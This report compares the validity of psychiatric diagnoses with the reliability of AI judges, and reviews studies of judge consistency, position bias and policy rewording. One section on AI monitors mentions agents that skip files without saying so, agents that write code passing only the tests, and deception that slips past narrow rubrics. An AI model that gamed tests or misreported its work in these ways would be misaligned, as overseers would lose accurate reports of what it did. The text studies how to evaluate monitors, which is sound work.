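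*More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer, 1976) distinguishes the validity of a verdict from the validity of a category. A doctor who suspects that a patient has diabetes can check with a glucose test, but the test doesn't show whether diabetes is a valid category. That depends on whether the diagnosis helps doctors understand and treat the illness. Outside the organic brain disorders, psychiatrists had no laboratory test to check their verdicts, and Spitzer admitted that many of their categories had not proved useful either.

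### Two positions behind DSM-III

Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, wanted evidence beyond the symptoms used to define a disorder. Their 1970 paper, *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, listed five kinds: a clinical description, laboratory findings, separation from other disorders, follow-up of how patients fare, and studies of whether the disorder runs in families.

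Robins and Guze applied this method to schizophrenia. Follow-up and family studies separated patients with a poor outlook from those with a good one, and they concluded that the patients with a good outlook had a different illness rather than mild schizophrenia. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) reports that Robins and Guze expected to revise diagnoses as new data came in and accepted that most of the laboratory evidence would have to wait for advances in biology.

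Spitzer and others working on DSM-III thought agreement between clinicians had to come before validity. Spitzer and Fleiss had written in 1974 that a reliable system might not be valid, but that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". If clinicians apply a label inconsistently, the patients who receive it will be a mixed group, and researchers can't expect them to share a cause or respond to the same treatment. If only half the patients labelled schizophrenic have the illness, a perfect blood test for it would come back negative for the other half, and researchers might wrongly discard the test.

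The St. Louis group replied that reliability without validity was meaningless, according to Ghaemi and Ruffalo's opinion piece in Psychiatric Times, *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*. Still, Spitzer had built on the St. Louis criteria, and both sides saw the DSM-III diagnoses as starting points for further tests.

Spitzer was right that random error limits how accurate a diagnosis can be, but his argument gives no reason to expect validity to improve when agreement does.

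### How a definition can be reliable and incomplete

Regier and colleagues, who ran the DSM-5 field trials, used fever to explain the problem. Two nurses with thermometers will nearly always agree about who has a fever, but patients with fevers have many different diseases. The researchers describe fever as a partial criterion because clinicians can assess it reliably but need other criteria to identify patients with the same underlying illness. A more exact temperature threshold would improve agreement without supplying those other criteria.

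The diagnosis of major depression has a similar weakness. A patient qualifies with five of nine symptoms, and *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025) cites a count of at least 227 qualifying combinations. Two clinicians could agree perfectly on who qualifies and still put patients with very different problems in one group.

Spitzer's own criteria for schizophrenia also show that a reliable diagnosis can be wrong. In 1973 the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that eight healthy people had gained admission to 12 psychiatric hospitals by claiming to hear voices, and that all but one of the admissions led to a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Spitzer attacked the study and offered explicit criteria as the real remedy for unreliable diagnosis. An early version had achieved a kappa of 0.88 among 68 inpatients. But Spitzer acknowledged in a note to the criteria that Rosenhan's impostors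 would have met the requirements for "probable" schizophrenia.

Spitzer argued that reliability is a property of a procedure applied to a particular population, and that real patients rarely fake their symptoms. He quoted the psychiatrist Seymour Kety, who pointed out that someone who secretly drank a quart of blood and then vomited it in an emergency room would also get the wrong diagnosis. That is a fair defence of the psychiatrists, but it also means accepting that clinicians can agree because they have all received the same misleading evidence.

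Narrowing a definition can even raise agreement while making the diagnosis less accurate. In a hypothetical clinic, 100 of 200 patients have an illness. Sixty of those 100 hear voices, which every clinician notices. The other 40 are only withdrawn, and each clinician, judging independently, recognizes the illness in them half the time. No clinician diagnoses the illness in a patient who doesn't have it.

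| Definition of the illness | Kappa | Ill patients each clinician diagnoses | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices or withdrawal | 0.79 | 80% | 0.82 |
| Voices only | 1.00 | 60% | 0.65 |

Dropping withdrawal from the definition removes every disagreement, but the clinicians now miss all 40 withdrawn patients instead of half. The theoretical limit on the diagnoses' correlation with the truth rises from 0.89 to 1, while the actual correlation falls. Test theorists know of a related effect, which *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* credits Gulliksen with discovering in 1945. Under certain conditions, making test scores more reliable makes them less valid.

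Real criteria have left people out too. The St. Louis group's 1972 criteria included a category for "undiagnosed psychiatric illness", and Guze and colleagues found that it applied to as many as a third of their cases. Using this category may have been more honest than forcing a diagnosis on those patients, but we can learn little about them from an agreement figure for the named disorders.

Whether a narrow definition leaves out something important depends on what it is used for. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, compare two definitions of schizophrenia. The DSM-IV definition predicts outcome well, largely because it requires symptoms to have lasted for some time. A much broader definition, which includes a spectrum of related conditions, is better for identifying a highly heritable syndrome. A geneticist who used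 only the narrow definition would exclude some of the people most relevant to the research.

Merging categories can also raise agreement, whether or not the boundaries between them were real. Several of the more reliable diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials, including autism spectrum disorder, were broad categories formed this way. A rise in kappa therefore doesn't show whether a manual has put the boundaries between diagnoses in the right place.

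### Validation after DSM-III

The DSM-III task force hoped that validation would follow once reliability improved. Montero-Espinoza describes how the manual's popularity grew faster than efforts to validate its categories. Early reports of better agreement helped promote it around the world, and it became the standard for training and research.

Even the gain in agreement may have been smaller in ordinary hospitals than in research. *Variability in clinical diagnoses during the ICD-8 and ICD-10 era* (Nordgaard, Jessen and colleagues, 2016) found that diagnoses in five Copenhagen departments became no more uniform after explicit criteria were introduced, although the study could not control for other changes over the period.

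Ghaemi and Ruffalo argue that only a few diagnoses robustly meet the classic tests, such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and borderline personality disorder. They accuse psychiatrists of settling for reliability and concentrating on symptom counts, which are easy to standardize, while neglecting genetics and the course of an illness. In their view, the criteria for major depression and several other disorders have hardly changed since 1980.

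Kendell and Jablensky set a stricter test, which even schizophrenia had not passed. They considered a disorder defined by its symptoms to be valid only if researchers had found a "zone of rarity" around it, meaning that few people have symptoms midway between that disorder and neighbouring disorders or normal health. Most attempts to find such gaps had failed, but Kendell and Jablensky thought most of the necessary research had never been done.

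They also found a flaw in Robins and Guze's method. Robins and Guze took the fact that a disorder runs in families as strong evidence that it is a distinct illness. But relatives would also resemble one another if symptoms varied continuously, with no natural boundaries. When their criteria failed to predict outcomes perfectly, Robins and Guze concluded that the criteria needed refining, without considering that there might be no boundary to find. Even a much greater effort at validation could therefore have failed to confirm the existing categories.

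### The NIMH decision

On April 29, 2013, weeks before DSM-5 came out, Thomas Insel, director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), announced that the institute would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". In the post, republished on The Health Care Blog as *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), Insel argued that researchers could not build a better system while treating the DSM as the gold standard. He said they had been rejecting biological markers that didn't match a DSM category, even though the category itself might be wrong. He compared this to deciding that electrocardiograms are useless because many patients with chest pain have normal ones.

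The alternative was the Research Domain Criteria, a framework NIMH had begun in 2009. Researchers would collect genetic, imaging, physiological and cognitive data across existing diagnoses and see how patients grouped. Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* presented the announcement as a rejection of the manual, but the magazine's *No One Is Abandoning the DSM* pointed out that Insel had never said so. Two weeks later, Insel and the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association issued a joint statement that still supported the DSM for clinical use.

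Abandoning the categories doesn't remove the measurement problem. Montero-Espinoza notes that the new framework still relies on traditional symptoms such as anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. Questionnaires define anhedonia so differently that the same person could meet one definition and not another. The developers of one widely used scale tried to exclude the kind of anhedonia found in depression.

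The dispute over validity continues. In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published a roadmap for the next DSM, which would add biological markers as they become available (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). Critics replied in Psychiatric Times that this leaves open whether the existing diagnoses are valid (*Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity*, 2026).

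### The case for shared criteria

Kendell and Jablensky had doubts about validity, but they thought explicit criteria had been a great gain. Before then, psychiatrists had used "schizophrenia" so differently that nobody could be sure two studies of it concerned similar patients. Shared criteria let researchers repeat one another's work and find out whether a category is a poor one.

A diagnosis can also be useful without a single underlying cause or a natural boundary. Blood pressure varies continuously, so doctors have to choose where hypertension begins, but the diagnosis still guides treatment. Kendell and Jablensky call a diagnosis useful if it provides real information about outcome or treatment, or leads to testable predictions about causes. By that standard, many psychiatric diagnoses are very useful. Spitzer gave the example of patients who hear voices because of schizophrenia, depression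 or mania. In the 1970s the best-supported treatments for the three differed, so it mattered which diagnosis a patient received.

Spitzer added that clinicians can't wait for a fully validated system. Doing nothing is also a decision, so a psychiatrist who has to decide whether a patient is likely to attempt suicide must act on the best available judgment, even when agreement between psychiatrists is poor.

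Ghaemi and Ruffalo object that usefulness is a dangerous substitute for truth. They point out that for much of the twentieth century, psychiatrists found it useful to regard homosexuality as a mental illness. This is a good argument against relying on what clinicians find convenient, but a weaker one against Kendell and Jablensky's definition, under which researchers can check whether a label predicts anything. Even an accurate prediction, however, doesn't show that a condition is an illness, because that is partly a question of values.

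### How far the analogy with AI judges goes

A developer can tighten a judge's rubric the way psychiatrists tightened their criteria. Suppose several AI judges disagree about whether agents deceived their users. The developer could instead ask them whether the agent's final message contains a statement inconsistent with the log. The judges would probably agree more often, but they would clear any agent that misled its user by leaving something out. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, a rubric like this would have missed every agent that skipped files and did not say so.

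The judge that Rodrigues used on the trip-planning agents counted any mention of Lisbon as an error, which is like mistaking a fever for a disease.

Insel's complaint about gold standards also applies to human reference labels, since a judge will score lower for correctly flagging misconduct that the human labelers missed.

The analogy does not hold where someone can check whether an AI judgment is correct. Evaluators can plant misconduct in a transcript, run the tests that an agent claims its code passes, or compare files before and after a session. Psychiatrists cannot create a known case of schizophrenia to test whether clinicians detect it. A category such as "deleted files without permission" also does not need a natural boundary or a common cause, because the developer has forbidden the action and the evaluator only has to establish whether it happened.

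Like Spitzer's glucose test, checks of this kind show whether the judge was right about a particular case, but not whether the rubric covers the misconduct that matters. An agent can pass every test by writing code that works only on those tests. Spitzer's point about populations also applies. Planted sabotage may be more obvious than anything an agent does unprompted, so validating a judge takes more than planted cases.

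Harmfulness and deceptive intent are much closer to psychiatric diagnoses. Whether an answer is harmful depends on who reads it, what they do with it and how much weight different harms deserve. A log can show that an agent said something false, but usually not whether it was mistaken or trying to mislead. An evaluator can instruct a model to deceive, so that the correct label for that transcript is known, but deception that nobody asked for may look different.

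For these judgments, Robins and Guze's approach suggests looking for evidence outside the transcript. If "deceptive" means more than "wrong", the label should predict how the system behaves elsewhere. A deceptive model should make more false statements when they help it reach a goal than when they don't, whereas a careless one should make them in both situations. Evaluators have an advantage over psychiatrists because they can rerun the same system many times and change one detail.

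A judge's label may also be useful even when nobody can say exactly what it measures. If a judge ranks transcripts by how "concerning" they are, people can read the top hundred and a random hundred and count the serious problems in each. Finding clearly more in the top hundred would justify using the judge to decide what to read first, but a high score would still not be proof that a model meant to deceive anyone.

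## Experiments that put the same question to the same judge again

When researchers put the same questions to an AI judge repeatedly, the results differ widely between experiments. In some, the judge almost never changes its answers, and in others it changes more than a third of them.

### Why identical input can produce different verdicts

At any temperature above 0, the software draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the model's probabilities. Many judges write their reasoning before the verdict, so a different word early on can lead to a different verdict. A fixed random seed makes the draws repeatable, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that it doesn't control the arithmetic that produces the probabilities.

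Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, even though the software always picks the most probable token at that setting, which should make every answer the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the lab's account of the problem, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

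A server's batch size (the number of requests it processes together) changes with its load. When the batch size changes, the software splits up its long sums differently, which slightly shifts the probabilities of the next token. This is normally harmless, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that it can change the output when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. Everything the model writes afterwards then builds on a different text. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the effect is especially strong in models that reason at length before answering, and the number and type of chips also affect the output.

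Engineers can keep the order of the additions the same for every batch size. With that change, Thinking Machines Lab got the same answer all 1,000 times. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added the change to SGLang, a program for running models on servers. This change reduces throughput by about 61.5% in the original version and about 34% in SGLang, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

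The model itself can also change, because some model names are aliases that a provider can redirect to a new version without telling anyone. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders, and in every pair the two differed in harshness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, so a school that switched between them would have seen scores drop sharply even if the students' writing had not changed. These were openly named versions, so the comparison shows how much a silent switch could affect scores but not how often one occurs. Scoring the same 20 essays again after each change would usually have revealed four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

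### Repeated judgments of summaries and conversations

*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) was an early proposal to measure this kind of consistency with McDonald's omega, a coefficient from psychology that estimates how much of the variation in a set of judgments comes from something they all share. Three small open models picked the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times over. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The exact values are hard to interpret because psychologists designed omega for numerical scores, and answers lettered A to E have no natural order.

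In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier used Krippendorff's alpha instead. They gave three judges the same material three times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In another, it read two chatbots' conversations with a user and picked the better one or declared a tie. The accuracy figures below are for the summary task. Each is the average of sensitivity and specificity, measured against human labels.

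| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a majority vote | Accuracy with sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs, which made little difference to alpha. This is expected, since extra runs measure a judge's consistency more precisely but don't improve it.

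Consistency also depended on what the judge was assessing. When the models rated 1,700 summaries from 1 to 5, repeated ratings from DeepSeek and Qwen agreed well on coherence and factual consistency but poorly on fluency.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling makes a judge less accurate. Their evidence is weak because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

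### Fifty comparisons of closely matched answers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the one the judge gave most often for that question. The median across questions was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of questions produced most of the disagreement. On the worst question, 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its most common one. A rate above 50% was possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

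This "flip rate" understates how often two runs disagree. If 20% of the verdicts on a question favour one answer and 80% the other, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%.

Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and the judges' average scores for the two sets of answers were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so some of the flips may come from position bias rather than sampling.

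The judges also scored each answer separately. The intraclass correlations were only 0.58 and 0.77, even though the typical random error was 0.6 of a point on the ten-point scale. The correlations were low largely because the answers differed little in quality, which is another case of range restriction.

### Zhu and Zhang's pass marks

Most studies report a judge's consistency and leave readers to decide whether it is good enough. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set their pass marks in advance. They wanted to test whether a judge could tell from the first steps of a solution whether the final answer would be right, but they first required its readings to be repeatable. The judge failed that requirement twice, so they never tested their original question.

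In the first of these tests, GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A Qwen model at temperature 0 read part or all of each solution, and Zhu and Zhang used the probability it assigned to "correct" as the solution's score. They repeated a tenth of the readings in the same session. The scores changed little, by a median of 0.007 against a permitted 0.03. But when Zhu and Zhang ranked the four solutions by score, the first and second rankings had a median correlation of only 0.40. The pass mark was 0.90, and 29 of the 31 groups they could compare fell below it.

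In the second test, the judge ranked ten solutions in a single reply. The next day, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests, byte for byte, and 78 produced the same ranking, short of the 99 they had required. The technical records showed no fault, since every request got a valid reply from the same named model.

Zhu and Zhang attribute their results to near-ties between solutions, unstable computation and a bias towards particular answer labels.

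The near-ties explain most of the first failure. For about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was little to rank. The two closest scores in a group typically differed by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while a score typically changed by about 20 million times that much on a second reading. Twelve of the 32 groups contained exact ties. The correlation was highest, at 0.77, when the judge had seen half of each solution. It was 0 when the judge had seen only a quarter, because the solutions had not yet diverged. It was also 0 when the judge had seen the full solutions, because it gave all the correct ones almost the same score.

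The next-day test shows that the output could change on identical input. Requiring an exact match made these changes look larger, because ten solutions form 45 pairs and a single swap makes the whole ranking count as different. Across the 100 replays, 98.6% of pairs kept their order, and the top choice stayed the same 95 times. If each pair had changed independently, about 53% of the rankings would have matched exactly. In fact 78% did, because the swaps were concentrated in fewer rankings.

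Zhu and Zhang found the label bias in an earlier version of the first test, where the judge answered A for one verdict and B for the other. When they swapped the meanings of the letters, the rankings tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. After that, they asked every question both ways and averaged the results. This cancels most of the bias, so the bias probably doesn't explain the correlation of 0.40.

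### Time, provider and server load

Zhu and Zhang sent the judge the same 100 ranking requests five times on each of two days to check their initial belief that it had drifted overnight. Two runs typically agreed on 80.5% of the rankings when they were on the same day and 80.0% when they were on different days. Over five further days, the figures were 81.5% for the same day and 81.0% for different days. Waiting a day therefore made almost no difference, although the judge was noticeably less stable on one day than on the others.

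Switching providers didn't solve the problem either. Same-day agreement was 74% for a Mistral model, 78% for Qwen, 85% for OpenAI and 88% for DeepSeek. These figures measure consistency, not how well the models judge.

Some providers return a system fingerprint, a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind a reply. DeepSeek's code never changed, even though its rankings did. OpenAI's code took 19 values in one day, and replies that shared a code agreed no more often (85%) than replies that didn't (88%). An evaluator who checked only these codes could not have told which verdicts were repeatable.

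Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight judge on their own server, using software with the fixed order of additions. Repeated rankings disagreed 1.28% of the time when the server was otherwise idle and 10.75% of the time when it was handling eight other streams of requests, an 8.4-fold increase. These figures leave out malformed rankings. If malformed rankings count as disagreements, as the original rules required, the rates were 7.2% and 17.0%, an increase of only about 2.4-fold.

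Either way, load had an effect that the software should have prevented. The test covered one model on one server, so it shows that load can cause instability of this size, but not that load caused it at the commercial providers. Evaluators who rely on such software should therefore test it under realistic load, even though Thinking Machines Lab got perfect repeatability from its own version.

Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task was nearly a worst case, because the judge had to rank solutions that were almost indistinguishable. A judge that compares clearly different answers could be much more stable. But they didn't realize how close the solutions were until the first test had failed, and other evaluators could make the same mistake.

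### Why other studies find agreement above 0.9

Some judges are almost perfectly consistent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were identical across three runs. The six cheapest judges in Sunkavalli's study had reliabilities of 0.90 to 1.00 from a single call at temperature 0. These results are compatible with the low ones from other experiments because the experiments used different cases, output formats, temperatures and models.

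Sunkavalli chose essays from across the range of human scores, which makes reliability higher than it would be with closely matched cases. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's judges were less consistent on simple reading questions, where all five answers were usually correct, than on hard reasoning questions, where all five were usually wrong. The researchers think the judges struggled to choose between several good answers.

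The output format can matter just as much. The same replies in Zhu and Zhang's replays look unstable when compared as full rankings (78% agreement) and very stable when compared as pairs (98.6%). A monitor that only has to pick the most suspicious of ten transcripts doesn't need to rank the other nine the same way each time. When Schroeder and Wood-Doughty gave their judges the correct answer and asked only whether a response matched it, omega rose to about 0.99.

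In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The earlier studies that Norman and colleagues review also suggest that judges are more consistent at lower temperatures. In Sunkavalli's data, a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much less sensitive, and its scores barely changed when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.3.

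A low temperature can also hide how uncertain a judge is. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty warn of "fixed randomness", where a judge repeats one draw from its possible answers and so appears certain. A judge that would choose answer A 55% of the time at a higher temperature might choose it every time at temperature 0. Several runs at the higher temperature would split, and the evaluator would then know to have a person review the case.

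The choice of model matters even when the prompt and temperature stay the same. On the summaries in *Rating Roulette*, alpha was 0.33 for Llama and 0.79 for Qwen. A high alpha for one judge on one task is therefore poor evidence about another judge or task.

### What voting and averaging repair

The obvious remedy for an inconsistent judge is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. The table shows how often the majority is right when there are two possible verdicts and the runs are independent.

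| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 3 runs | Majority of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps when the judge is usually right about a case, makes little difference when it is right about half the time, and removes the occasional correct verdict when it is usually wrong. In *Rating Roulette*, the majority verdict from three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the verdict from a single run, so the judges must have been right more often than not on many of the cases where their verdicts varied.

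Yagubyan estimates that three votes are enough for a 90% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs, and 11 for a 95% chance. The less stable half of the questions needed 15 votes to reach 90%. Yagubyan calls the remaining mismatches incorrect, but the experiment compares verdicts only with the judge's own majority, so it can't show how many were right.

Averaging can't separate cases that the judge scores the same. Zhu and Zhang simulated the first test with 500 samples for every reading, which would have taken 748,000 calls. The median correlation between rankings rose only to 0.57, and none of the 500 simulated repeats passed. Combining whole rankings of ten solutions worked much better in another simulation, where exact agreement rose from about 80% with one call to 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. But that simulation treated each reply as a copy of one stable ranking with small random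 errors, which were bound to average out.

Averaging over many cases also reduces noise, though not always enough to separate models of similar quality. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector tasks, ran its GPT-4o mini judge ten times on 200 cases per task. The average scores were stable enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

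Repeating a question does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. In another experiment, Zhu and Zhang asked a judge to rank one correct solution against nine that contained known errors, and ran each request four times. Its ranking changed between runs for only 2.5% of the pairs. Yet for the off-by-one mistakes with the largest effect on the answer, it ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in only 12 of 36 comparisons. Because the rankings changed so rarely, a vote over the four runs would probably have left most of those wrong rankings in place.

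## Experiments that change the order or wording of the question

If an AI judge always picks the first answer it sees, researchers can detect this by swapping the answers, but not by running the same prompt again. They also reword the judge's instructions or change a text's layout without changing its meaning. None of these changes should affect the verdict, so researchers count how often the verdict changes.

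Only changes beyond the judge's ordinary run-to-run noise are due to the new order or wording.

### Swapping the answers for 21 judges

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, with verdicts from human experts. JudgeBench has 350 items, including mathematics and coding problems, with labels based on correctness rather than taste. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so judges that reason at length may behave differently.

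All the judges saw the MT-Bench answers in both orders. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the answer shown first. A judge with no position preference would score 0, and one that always chose the same position would score 0.5. For 17 judges, the researchers also ran each comparison three to five times and reported how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. Five of these judges show the range of results. The repeat-run and position-bias figures are for MT-Bench.

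| Judge | Repeat-run agreement | Position bias | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, JudgeBench | Kappa with JudgeBench labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.84 |
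| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.88 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat-run agreement of the 17 judges and the highest position bias of all 21. An evaluator who only repeated the prompts would have ranked it the most dependable judge, although swapping the order of the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

The figure of 0.192 is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of position bias. If a judge never declares a tie, a pair that it judges on content gives one win to each place across the two orders. Only pairs whose verdict changes with the order can move the first place's share of wins away from 0.5, so position bias can't exceed half the proportion of changed verdicts. For Qwen on MT-Bench, that limit is about 0.095. Ties may explain the discrepancy, since a judge that often declared ties would give the first place fewer than half the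 wins even if it favoured neither place. The proportion of changed verdicts is therefore safer evidence, and it supports the same conclusion about Qwen.

Order has little effect on some judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 2% to 4% of their verdicts when the order was swapped, and they also agreed most closely with the JudgeBench labels. Position bias was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.002, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, both at 0.004.

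A judge with low position bias can still change individual verdicts when the answers are swapped. GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of only 0.013, yet 13.7% of its MT-Bench verdicts changed. A judge can favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others, and these preferences cancel out in the average. Some of the changes are probably noise, because GPT-5.4-mini's agreement across repeated runs was also among the lowest.

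Swapping the order of the answers changed an average of 9.9% of verdicts across the 17 judges on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. The rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini. A judge that can't tell which solution is correct has little to go on except the order, so a swap test on easy material may miss this effect of order.

Norman and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer longer answers. The correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They warn that this result comes from a single set of instructions, so it doesn't show that judges in general ignore length.

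### Why judges change places between benchmarks

The best judge on one benchmark was often mediocre on another. When judges were ranked by agreement with the reference labels, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on every benchmark. The paper says Claude Opus 4.6 did too, but its results put Opus fourth on RewardBench.

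These shifts in rank exaggerate how much the judges' performance differed on MT-Bench. All 21 kappas fell between 0.376 and 0.511, and Llama and MiniMax, 12 places apart, differed by only 0.035. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so some of that ranking may be due to chance. On JudgeBench, the kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, and MiniMax beat Llama by 0.43. Norman and colleagues point out that the benchmarks also measure different things. A judge can agree with people about which chatbot answer is nicer without being able to find an error in a proof.

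A developer who chose a judge by its MT-Bench rank could therefore end up with one that is poor at checking mathematics or code. For this reason, Norman and colleagues include testing on two contrasting benchmarks in the five-step protocol they recommend.

### How much agreement chance correction removes

Norman and colleagues' most striking claim is that correcting for chance removes 34 to 41 points of agreement on MT-Bench for every judge. According to the paper, a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48 when chance agreement is one third. The arithmetic gives a much higher value:

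κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78.

So chance correction would remove about 7 points rather than 37.

The percent agreement and kappa seem to cover different comparisons. MT-Bench's human experts could declare a tie, and the paper's percent agreement leaves out every comparison where they did. The paper reports no such exclusion for kappa, which seems to cover the full set. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 means that the judge matched 0.33 + 0.48 × 0.67 = 65% of all the labels. On these assumptions, including the ties accounts for about 20 points of the gap between the two figures, and correcting for chance accounts for about 17.

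The mismatch also undermines the chance agreement of 0.69 calculated for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the calculation is valid only if both figures cover the same items. The 0.69 is therefore not evidence that one MT-Bench label was much more common than the others.

RewardBench offers a check because every pair has a preferred answer, so there are no ties to leave out. Percent agreement on RewardBench averaged 91%. With two equally common labels, correcting for chance should lower that by about 9 points, and the reported drop was about 10.

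The MT-Bench kappas may still be correct. If so, they show that judges had trouble recognising when people found two answers equally good. If ties made up a third of the labels, a judge that agreed with people on 85% of the other labels and 65% of all labels would have matched only about a quarter of the ties. That is a weakness, but it has little to do with chance agreement. An agreement figure of 85% doesn't always correspond to a kappa below 0.5.

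### One judge, different position biases

The direction of a judge's position bias can differ between experiments. In Yagubyan's repeated comparisons, GPT-4o-mini usually chose the answer shown first for 21 of the 29 questions, more than chance would easily explain. GPT-4.1-mini did so for 17, which could be chance.

*BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite tendency in GPT-4o-mini when it compared summaries. The model's choice changed with the order in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of them it picked the summary shown second both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more extreme, picking the summary shown second both times in 794 comparisons and the one shown first both times in only one. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias in Norman and colleagues' study was only 0.041.

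GPT-5.4 also gave contrasting results in two studies. Its position bias of 0.083 was the fourth highest among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges. But in *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared chatbot replies that contained advertising, it was the only one with no clear order effect in either condition. Most of the others leaned towards the second version, while Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first.

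These experiments used different prompts, material and measures of bias, so we can't tell which difference matters most. But they show that a published bias figure poorly predicts how the same judge will behave with another prompt, so evaluators need to run the swap on their own cases.

Showing the judge every pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts prevents the order from favoring either answer overall. But when the judge's verdict changes with the order, the average is a tie, even though one answer may be clearly worse.

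### Rewording the rules

An AI judge that monitors agents usually reads a safety policy along with the agent's log. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tests whether the policy's phrasing affects the verdict. The researchers rewrote a policy by restructuring its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, or moving its exceptions to the front. Three people checked that each rewrite kept the meaning, including how strict the policy was and who had the burden of proof. To isolate the effect of phrasing, the researchers then subtracted the judge's disagreement with itself across three identical runs.

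For four small, cheap judges, the rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this noise. Moving the exceptions caused the most excess changes in three of the four. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes.

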